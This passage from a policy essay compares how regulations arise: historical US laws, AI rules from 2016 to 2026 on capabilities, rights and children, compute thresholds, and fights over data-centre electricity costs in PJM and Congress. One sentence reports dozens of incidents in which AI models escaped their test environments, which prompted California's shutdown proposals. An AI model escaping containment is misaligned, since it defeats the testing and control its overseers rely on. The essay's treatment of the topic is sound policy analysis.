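| Energy Policy and Conservation Act, 1975 | Distributional | Expiring price controls | Oil prices, fuel economy | Attached |
| Airline Deregulation Act, 1978 | Distributional | Inflation | End of fare control | Left unchanged |
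| Windfall Profit Tax Act, 1980 | Distributional | Second oil shock | Tax on oil | None |

Distributional grievances opened six of the twelve, or 50 percent. With so few laws that figure is very uncertain. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $\hat p = 0.5$, $n = 12$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. The result runs from 25 to 75 percent.

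Two of the codings are open to dispute. Libecap presents evidence that ranchers, butchers and meat exports were behind the 1891 act, but Olmstead and Rhode's work on livestock disease supports calling it a health law from the start. That change lowers the economic count from six to five, or 42 percent, with an interval from 19 to 68 percent. The coding of the food and drug act is just as arguable, because honest producers had been complaining about cheap substitutes for decades. If their complaint opened the issue, changing only that coding raises the count to seven, or 58 percent, with an interval from 32 to 81 percent. Changing both codings leaves the count at six.

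The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals because the formula assumes that the laws are independent draws from a larger population, which they are not. The commission created in 1887 supplied the evidence for the 1893 act, and Roosevelt signed the two 1906 acts on the same day. The share is therefore almost useless for predicting which kind of grievance is more likely to prompt the next law.

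In the table, all six laws that began with safety concerns ended as safety laws. Of the six that began with economic grievances, four stayed economic and two, the acts of 1891 and 1962, became mainly rules about safety or quality. All seven laws passed after publicity about deaths, injuries or filth were safety laws. Of the other five, only the 1891 act was. This fits the idea that the events just before a law passes shape its content. But the issue a law began with predicts its content almost as well, in ten of the twelve cases compared with eleven for publicity. The two predictions differ only on the 1962 act.

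### Grievances without laws

The table includes only laws that passed. It can show what share of the twelve laws began with an economic grievance, but a forecaster needs to know what share of economic grievances led to a law. No one has a reliable count of the economic grievances or the safety scares that occurred over this period. Suppose the country had 60 serious economic grievances and 15 frightening accidents or scandals, and each group produced six laws. Then 10 percent of the grievances and 40 percent of the safety scares would have led to a law. With 15 grievances and 60 scares, the percentages would be reversed.

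Choosing among the laws that passed creates a further bias. Laws that followed disasters are easier to find because people remember the disasters. Crowding out is harder to see because a safety bill that died while Congress was busy with oil leaves no statute to list. The list omits the 1974 act that postponed limits on car exhaust, a clear example of economic pressure weakening protections. Including it would make the list look less encouraging to safety advocates.

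Many safety scares have not led to laws. Steamboat explosions in 1824 and 1830 led to bills that failed. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a Senate proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers received 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Congress passed a narrower gun law only in 2022, after another school massacre.

The loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports is the most useful economic failure for thinking about AI. Congress voted in 2000 to give China permanent normal trade relations, and imports grew rapidly. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), estimated that the competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That was about 1.5 percent of the labor force, between the one-point rise in unemployment that Leicht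 thinks is politically unsustainable and the two points that Hall thinks a backlash would need. The episode doesn't cleanly test either threshold, because the losses built up over a dozen years and many people found other work.

David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) that places whose industries competed most with Chinese goods became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Moderate Democrats there lost ground to conservative Republicans in mostly white areas and to more liberal Democrats in areas where minorities were the majority. These changes in Congress did not produce a major trade law for years. In 2010 the House voted 348–79 for a bill against countries that kept their currencies artificially cheap, but the Senate never took it up. In 2011 the Senate passed its own version, 63–35, and the House leadership did not bring it to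 a vote. Congress did expand aid for workers who had lost their jobs to trade, in 2002 and 2009. Broad tariffs on Chinese goods came only in 2018, when President Trump imposed them under powers that Congress had granted in 1974.

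## AI rules on capabilities, rights and children, 2016–2025

The first rules on AI dealt with unfair decisions. In 2016 the European Union adopted its data protection law, which lets people contest important decisions that computers alone make about them, such as refusing a loan. The same year, the news organization ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labeled black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white ones.

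American states soon wrote their own rules. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) cites an Illinois law against using race in software that screens job and credit applicants, and a Colorado ban on insurers' use of discriminatory algorithms. Supporters of these laws were concerned about unequal treatment rather than high prices or a catastrophe.

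### The case for capability rules

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI safety specialists argued for rules that would apply to the few most powerful models, whatever people used them for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for licensing when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller case that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that developers should have to assess the risks before release because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people misusing a released model, and copies spread quickly.

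Such rules looked easy to run, because only a handful of companies could afford to train a frontier model. Regulators could also pick out those models with a number. Training consists of a vast number of additions and multiplications, and the total is roughly

$$C = N \times F \times u \times t,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $F$ is how many operations each can do per second, $u$ is the share of that peak speed they achieve, and $t$ is the time in seconds. Suppose a company has 25,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of their peak. Together they do $10^{19}$ operations a second and reach $10^{26}$ in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The company knows all four numbers before it starts. It cannot know as early what the model will be able to do.

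The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that the threat of lawsuits is too weak a deterrent when a company can do more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a precaution costs a developer \$1 billion and cuts the chance of a \$1 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution is well worth taking because it prevents \$10 billion in expected harm. But a developer with only \$50 billion to lose would save just \$500 million in expected damages, so it would be better off financially skipping the precaution. Courts also can't repair a catastrophe by awarding money to the survivors.

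By Stigler's reasoning, though, so small a group of companies would also find it easy to organise against the rules.

### The executive order and the AI Act

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, how they were protecting it from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was $10^{23}$. The order also asked for studies of AI's effect on jobs, but the binding duties on developers concerned safety. Biden did not need a vote in Congress, so the order did not depend on an event to revive a stalled proposal. Because Congress had not passed it, the order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

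The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Three months earlier, the Dutch government had resigned because tax officials, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The proposal's original aims were to protect rights and keep products safe. It would ban a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. Most of its requirements applied to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit and policing. Their makers would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

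ChatGPT was released while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the act, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties on such models with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own AI companies. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, with European elections due the following June, and the act became law in 2024.

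Under the new chapter, every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk." The maker must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The maker can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add smaller models that do. The capability rules became law inside a statute mainly about rights, much as the 1975 fuel economy standards became law inside one mainly about prices.

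The EU has since revised the act to simplify it and reduce the regulatory burden, and the changes took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring now start 16 months later than planned, and those on AI inside regulated products 12 months later, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties on high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Commission's AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Lawmakers also added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026. They cover child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*.

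Economic pressure from businesses worried about compliance costs delayed the rules on rights but left the rules on capabilities unchanged. Households with economic grievances played little part. An American act of 1974 similarly postponed limits on car exhaust.

### California and New York

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, he borrowed the $10^{26}$ threshold from Biden's order and limited the bill to models that also cost more than \$100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. According to CSIS, the bill also put duties on companies that rent out computing power. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

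Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger, because a small, specialized model might be just as harmful as a large one. The same day, he signed two bills against AI-made sexual images of children.

Newsom also appointed a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. In July he expanded it to follow the experts' advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbyists then got parts of it removed. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue that makes a developer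 "large" from \$100 million to \$500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update that definition. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the requirements that remained. A large developer that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish its plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or injures more than 50 people or does more than \$1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to \$1 million per violation. It doesn't require anyone to hold back a dangerous model. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules by letting companies design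 their own precautions and giving officials the means to check them.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to \$10 million for a first violation and \$30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to \$1 million and \$3 million. RAISE is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can update the definitions.

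Fear of catastrophe prompted both laws and shaped their content, but neither needed a disaster to pass. In California, a report that the governor had commissioned led to the law's passage, and New York then followed. CSIS observes that the toughest state proposals failed and that the laws that passed mostly require what leading companies already do. Drug makers lost a similar fight against tougher rules in 1962 because thalidomide had frightened the public, but AI companies faced no such pressure in 2025.

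That may be changing. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, California's governor announced recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The shutdown requirement had been among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and none of the state bills CSIS compared had revived it.

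### Does the threshold still find the frontier?

Supporters of compute thresholds saw them as a first filter, not a direct measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended them as a way to pick out models for closer examination. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold would eventually catch routine models while missing smaller ones with more efficient training. LawAI, a legal research institute, raised the same possibility in its comments on the draft of the California experts' report, citing distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one.

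The critics got strong evidence in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably fewer, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, which adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. This matters because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes.

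Anthropic is probably still covered as a company. A company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, pointed out that the statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more computation. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a frontier model. A Claude model trained with $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations could be among the best in the world and need no report, while EU law, which has a lower threshold, would presume that it posed a systemic risk.

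The EU's line won't last forever either. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a capability that took $10^{26}$ operations in late 2023 would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24}$$

by late 2026, which is below both thresholds. A lower line would catch more such models, along with many that nobody worries about. More than 30 models had already passed $10^{25}$ by May 2026, according to Epoch figures that the consulting site Tech Jacks Solutions cites. Legislators who want to watch the few leading companies can keep a high line and raise it. If they want to catch a particular danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, they need to test for it, because the compute it requires keeps falling.

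One possible replacement is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for voluntary limits on companies. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but noted that loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, when it practices tasks such as writing code. California's technology department must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change SB 53's definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Any change will need another bill because legislators gave no official the power to update the definitions.

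### China and South Korea

China issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared. Services open to the public must uphold "core socialist values," respect privacy and keep children from becoming dependent on them. Those able to influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials first wanted to control what people read, and the sudden success of chatbots led them to act. They then softened the text because of their economic ambitions. A draft from April would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final version requires only effective measures to improve it and exempts products that companies don't offer to the public.

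China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms addressed an economic grievance. In 2020 a magazine had described how delivery apps gave riders impossible deadlines and docked their pay for missing them. The rules require companies that manage workers through software to protect those workers' pay and rest.

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024, after years of competing bills, and took effect in January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, through support for research and data centers, because the government hoped for economic growth and wanted the country to become one of the world's leading AI powers. The act also requires labels on AI-generated content and extra care with systems that affect health, hiring or loans. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a threshold the government set by decree, must assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine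 is 30 million won, about \$20,000.

### Children and fake images

In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used an AI tool to make fake nudes from classmates' photographs, then spread them on Snapchat. One of the girls, Elliston Berry, was 14. Her family tried for months to get the pictures removed, and succeeded after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not take it up before the session ended. In 2025 First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, the House passed it 409–2, and President Trump signed it in May.

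Besides making publication a crime, the act requires websites and apps to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the deadline, but large platforms including Meta supported the bill. It was easier to pass than SB 1047 because real victims could testify, the remedy was familiar, and most of the work fell on websites that host images, leaving the companies that train models largely untouched. Similarly, after a scandal over fake sexual images of students and teachers on the messaging app Telegram, South Korea's legislature made it a crime in September 2024 even to possess or watch such images, three months before it passed the AI Basic Act.

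A second group of laws dealt with chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on the app Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. The technology site Built In mentions such deaths to explain why states often regulate before Congress does, since they may feel a technology's harms first. New York had already passed a law in 2025 requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. That October California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which added protections for minors, including reminders to take a break at least every three hours, and gave injured users the right to sue. He vetoed a stricter bill the same day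 because he thought it might keep minors from using chatbots at all.

Laws that protect suicidal users are safety regulation but not capability rules, because a weak model can hurt a lonely teenager as easily as a strong one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects privacy and dignity, so it fits neither the expectation that economic grievances will drive regulation nor the expectation that safety concerns will.

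| Rule | Opening cause | Passing event | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Control of content | Success of chatbots | Content, registration |
| U.S. executive order, 2023 | Safety | None needed | Reports on powerful models |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Rights, product safety | Approaching elections | Rights, with a capability chapter |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 | Hopes for growth | No clear event | Promotion, labels, some safety |
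| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Fake images of teenagers | First lady's campaign | Removal of images |
| SB 53, 2025 | Safety | Experts' report | Disclosure by developers |
| SB 243, 2025 | Harm to children | Lawsuits over suicides | Chatbot safeguards |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety | Deal to match California | Disclosure by developers |

None of these eight rules followed a price shock. Safety concerns started the push for three of them, or four if SB 243 is counted. The events that led to passage are less certain than in the historical cases, because several of these rules passed without a dramatic turning point.

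### AI laws in bad economic years

A lack of price shocks does not mean that the economy made no difference. Parinandi and colleagues looked for its influence in 181 AI bills that American state legislatures considered from 2018 to August 2022, of which 27 became law. They followed each state year by year and estimated what made it more likely to pass its first AI law. The main economic terms were

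$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - 1.04\,U - 2.51\,I + \dots,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a first law that year, $U$ is the state's unemployment rate and $I$ is national inflation. The remaining terms include income, party control and the passage of time. Take a state with a 20 percent chance of passing a law. One more point of unemployment would cut that to about 8 percent. The estimate is loose, however, and its 95 percent range runs from about 3 percent to 19 percent, which is almost no change.

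States also introduced fewer AI bills when unemployment was higher. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers feared seeming indifferent to jobs if they took up AI in hard times. But in their analysis of 32 floor votes, legislators were more likely to vote yes when unemployment and inflation were higher, though this result weakened or vanished in some versions of the model. On consumer-protection bills, party mattered more. The estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8 percent for Democrats and 84 percent for Republicans.

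The inflation result deserves little weight. Inflation was the same for every state in a given year, so the study had only a handful of different values, and any other national change over those years could explain the pattern. The unemployment result has a similar problem, because unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut legislative sessions short and took up most of lawmakers' attention.

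The study also counts very different laws as AI policy. Of the 33 bills it lists, 15 are not about protecting consumers, including one that set up a partnership between Utah's universities and businesses. A state short of money might well put off a project like that without being less willing to regulate. The data end three months before ChatGPT's release, when hardly anyone blamed AI for lost jobs, so they can't be used to test for the backlash that Hall expects.

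## Electricity bills and data centers, 2024–2026

None of the AI rules that governments adopted up to 2025 followed a price shock, but by the middle of that year an electricity price shock had reached households in the eastern United States. PJM Interconnection runs the power grid for about 65 million people in 13 states, from New Jersey to northern Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. Suppliers there buy electricity by the hour and must also buy capacity, which is a power plant owner's promise to be ready to run when the grid is most strained.

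### How one auction changed the bill

PJM buys most of this capacity by auction. Owners offer their plants at a price, PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and every accepted plant receives the highest accepted price. New plants take years to build, so the price can jump when demand catches up with supply. Suppose owners offer 98 units at \$30 and another 5 at \$250. If PJM needs 97 units, it pays \$30 for each, or \$2,910 in total. If it needs 100, it pays \$250 for each, or \$25,000 in total, so a 3 percent increase in demand raises the cost more than eightfold.

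Something similar happened in July 2024. For the year that began that June, capacity cost \$28.92 per megawatt-day in most of the region. The July auction, for the following year, set a price of \$269.92, and the region's total capacity cost went from \$2.2 billion to \$14.7 billion. A home that draws 2.5 kilowatts (0.0025 megawatts) at the peak hour pays roughly

$$P \times 0.0025 \times 30$$

dollars a month for capacity, where $P$ is the auction price. The sum leaves out reserves, taxes and every other charge on the bill.

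| Year beginning in June | Auction price per megawatt-day | Monthly cost for the example home |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | \$28.92 | \$2.17 |
| 2025 | \$269.92 | \$20.24 |
| 2026 | \$329.17 | \$24.69 |
| 2027 | \$333.44 | \$25.01 |

PJM set the last of these prices in December 2025. That price and the 2026 price were both at a cap that PJM had agreed to after Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with federal regulators. PJM calculated that the December 2025 price would have been \$529.80 without the cap, which would cost the example home about \$40 a month.

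In some places, actual bills rose by close to the calculated amount. The Pew Research Center reported in October 2025 that the average household could expect to pay about \$18 more a month in western Maryland and \$16 more in Ohio. Other households in the region saw much smaller increases. A utility that still owns its power plants, as Dominion does in Virginia, earns the higher capacity price as well as paying it, and regulators credit most of the gain to customers. Households on fixed-price contracts paid nothing extra until their contracts ended.

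### How much of it data centers caused

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the July 2024 auction without existing and expected data centers and found that the total cost would have been \$9.3 billion, or 63 percent, lower. At that share, data centers would account for about \$13 of the example home's \$20. The monitor estimated that data centers added \$6.5 billion to the December 2025 auction, or 40 percent of the total, although the price cap limited how much any cause could add.

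The monitor calculated the 63 percent by removing data centers and keeping the other causes of the price increase. It used the same approach to find that PJM had raised the cost of the July 2024 auction by about \$4.3 billion by leaving out two old Maryland plants that were staying open under special contracts. PJM had also begun to give many gas plants less credit for reliability after a winter storm in 2022 knocked them out. When the market is tight, removing any one of several causes would bring the price down sharply. Their separate effects can therefore add up to more than the whole increase, so the 63 percent is not data centers' share of the blame. It is fair to say both that the price would have been far lower without data centers and that PJM's own decisions raised it.

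Much of the demand was also a forecast. Before the December 2025 auction, PJM raised its estimate of peak demand by about 5,250 megawatts, nearly 5,100 of it from data centers. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project and build it only once. If forecasters count the project more than once, households pay now for capacity to supply data centers that will never be built.

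Two other figures appear often in the political argument. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale prices near some data centers rose by as much as 267 percent in five years. That increase is for the worst locations and is measured from a period when the pandemic had made power unusually cheap, and the wholesale price is only part of a household's bill. Gioino also cites Cornell researchers who found that data center operators pay about 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. This figure bears more directly on the fairness complaint, since it implies that other customers pay the rest.

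### When new demand lowers rates

A utility's poles, wires and substations cost about the same however much power flows through them, so a new customer can make everyone else's share smaller. Suppose a utility has \$1 billion of fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Fixed costs add 10 cents to each kilowatt-hour. A group of data centers then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and needs \$100 million a year of new equipment. The charge becomes

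$$\frac{1.1\ \text{billion}}{12\ \text{billion}} \approx 9.2\ \text{cents},$$

and every household saves money. If the data centers need \$400 million of equipment, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. The break-even point is \$200 million, where the new customers' equipment costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour they buy, the same as everyone else's.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, studied American retail electricity prices from 2019 to 2024 and found that states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. A 10 percent increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. In North Dakota, where demand grew very fast and data centers accounted for a large part of the growth, the inflation-adjusted price fell. The researchers traced most of the increases elsewhere to other factors, including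 spending on local wires, California wildfires and natural gas prices. Nationally, residential prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2024, not much more than consumer prices overall.

These findings are consistent with the monitor's because the study's data end in 2024, and PJM's new capacity price reached bills in June 2025. Before then, most grids had spare plants and wires, so new customers mainly helped pay for them. By the time of the PJM auctions, the spare plants had run out, and extra demand raised the price everyone paid. Virginia's legislative audit commission expected a similar change. Its 2024 review found that data centers had paid their full share so far, but that the cost of building for them could add \$14 to \$37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040.

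Data centers had little to do with the national rise in electricity prices up to 2024. From mid-2025, they probably added ten dollars or more to the monthly bills of the PJM households most exposed to the capacity price. Latitude Media, an energy trade publication, describes data centers as increasingly becoming "scapegoats" for electricity costs, which fits much of the country better than it fits Ohio or Maryland.

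### Special rates and local bans

State regulators were the first to respond. Under ordinary ratemaking, a utility divides the cost of new equipment among its customers. If it spends \$200 million on lines and substations for a data center that will use 10 percent of its power, the data center pays about \$20 million and the other customers pay \$180 million. If the data center's owner cancels the project after the utility has built the equipment, the other customers pay the full \$200 million.

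The usual remedy is a separate rate, with a minimum payment, for very large users. In November 2025 Virginia's regulators created one for Dominion customers that need at least 25 megawatts. From 2027 such a customer must sign a 14-year contract and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity it reserves, so one that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85. Ohio adopted a similar rule for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025, and requests from data centers there fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Developers apparently had no firm plans for much of the capacity they had requested, or were unwilling to go ahead at the new rate.

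Other states have tried different policies. Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat who sponsored the federal bill on the subject, listed some of them in July 2026. According to her office's *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026), Minnesota makes data centers pay into a fund for energy conservation and home weatherization, and Kansas rewards those that cut their electricity use when demand peaks.

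These rules deal with lines and substations better than with the capacity auction. A data center can pay for every wire that serves it and still raise the auction price for every household in the region, because all buyers pay the price of the most expensive plant the auction accepts. Only more supply, less demand or a price cap can hold that price down.

Moratoria reduce demand directly, at least locally. According to Gioino, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, froze permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, halted new grid connections until an audit was complete. Both acted before the November election. Castor counted at least 20 Florida counties and municipalities that had passed or discussed a moratorium. A local ban may do little for local bills. If the developer moves to the next county on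 the same grid, the auction price stays the same and the town that passed the ban loses the tax revenue.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

President Trump wanted more data centers built, and the White House began with a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. More than 300 utilities, cooperatives and technology companies signed it, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). The Ratepayer Protection Act would have put part of the pledge into law.

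The bill adds a ratemaking standard to the list that the 1978 act made state commissions consider. In the committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), the new standard applies to data centers that sign new contracts and need 100 megawatts or more at one site. Their rates should recover the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission line or local equipment the utility has to add for them, even if they later leave. The utility should also collect money or a financial guarantee before it builds. These rules would end the kind of cost sharing in the \$200 million example.

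The standard is stricter than the bill's requirement that states consider it. A state would have one year to start and two years to decide, and could then reject the standard. A state that had already held a proceeding on a comparable standard, or whose legislature had voted on one, would be exempt. The bill would therefore have mattered most in states that had not yet faced the problem, where a compulsory hearing could at least give critics the kind of opening that Joskow described in the 1970s.

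The House passed the bill in mid-September 2026, and the next day Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, a Republican in a close race, asked the Senate to approve it without a recorded vote. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected and asked the Senate to approve his own bill the same way. His bill would make payment compulsory. Ohio's other senator, Bernie Moreno, objected to that request. Husted defended the House bill partly as a way to keep data centers being built. He warned that if people thought each new one would raise their electricity bills, communities would reject projects, construction would slow and China would gain ground.

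On September 30 Republicans brought the bill up again, in one of the last votes before senators left to campaign. The vote was 57 to 43, short of the 60 needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) lists the four Democrats who voted to proceed: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, correctly pointed out that a state could consider the standard and do nothing. He called the bill "toothless" for that reason and wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim".

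Democrats also had an electoral motive. Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reports that they knew passage might help Husted, whose opponent, Sherrod Brown, was calling him the "face of data centers" in advertisements. This motive is hard to separate from their objection that the bill was weak. Republicans faced the reverse situation with the compulsory version, to which Moreno objected. Neither party let the other's bill through before the election, while about six in ten Americans favored limiting the number of new data centers.

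### The two GRID bills

Heinrich's alternative was the GRID Savings Act. It covers sites that need at least 150 megawatts and gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, authority over how they connect to the grid, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*. FERC would write rules that make these customers pay for the upgrades they need, and in return they would be connected faster. FERC was already moving in that direction and had issued orders on the subject to grid operators in June, according to the National Association of Counties.

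The similarly named GRID Act is much harsher. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. Starting 180 days after enactment, the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026) would ban running a data center of 20 megawatts or more unless all its power, including backup power, comes from off-grid sources. Existing centers would get ten years, but they would need a new federal certificate every year showing that they do not raise other people's rates, and could pay credits to offset any increase. Violations would cost at least \$1 million a day. Owners would also have to publish their power and water use, their land purchases and any subsidies they receive from utilities or governments.

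The GRID Act would take a data center out of the auction and off the wires, so it could not push up either cost. But it would also end the savings that the Berkeley Lab and Brattle researchers found, because a customer that leaves the grid no longer helps to pay for it. Data centers that generate their own power will probably burn natural gas, and if enough of them do, gas prices may rise for households and power plants. Heinrich's approach keeps the savings but depends on FERC to calculate the costs correctly, and I expect it would sometimes set them too high or too low.

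### The law that passed in December

The question of who pays came up again within weeks, as part of a larger bill. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up federal permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, and ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) describes it as the first major action by Congress since the midterms. The House approved it 249–176 on December 1 (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*), and Trump signed it two days later.

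The law's data center provision is compulsory. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026), large computing customers must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them, and FERC has 90 days to propose rules for dividing those costs. Sites can pay less if they accept non-firm service, which lets the grid operator cut them off when power is short. The provision covers cryptocurrency mines as well as AI data centers.

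How much this protects households depends on which costs FERC assigns. Transmission is only one part of the bill, and rules limited to it would not change the capacity price, which raised bills the most in PJM. The permitting sections might lower that price by making it easier to build power plants, but not for several years. But *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Kaine and people in Loudoun County, Virginia, home to one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, worried that the law would bring more data centers and higher utility costs.

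Schumer and 14 other Democrats voted for the bill in the Senate. Schumer's demand in September for a binding rule could explain his vote, but so could the end of the election, which Husted had lost. The deal seems to have begun before the election, though. A photograph in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) shows Heinrich and three other senators from both parties at a news conference about the permitting bill on September 30, the day the Ratepayer Protection Act failed. Heinrich therefore already had the stronger permitting bill in mind when his party blocked the weaker bill.

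Hawley voted no, as did many Democrats, some of whom wanted to wait until January, when their party would have more power. Oregon's senators tried to add a ban on data centers on public land, but Republican leaders did not allow the amendment votes the senators wanted. Environmental groups objected that the law limits court challenges and weakens protections for water and endangered species. Congress had made a similar trade for the Alaska pipeline in 1973.

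| Measure | Sites covered | Main requirement | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
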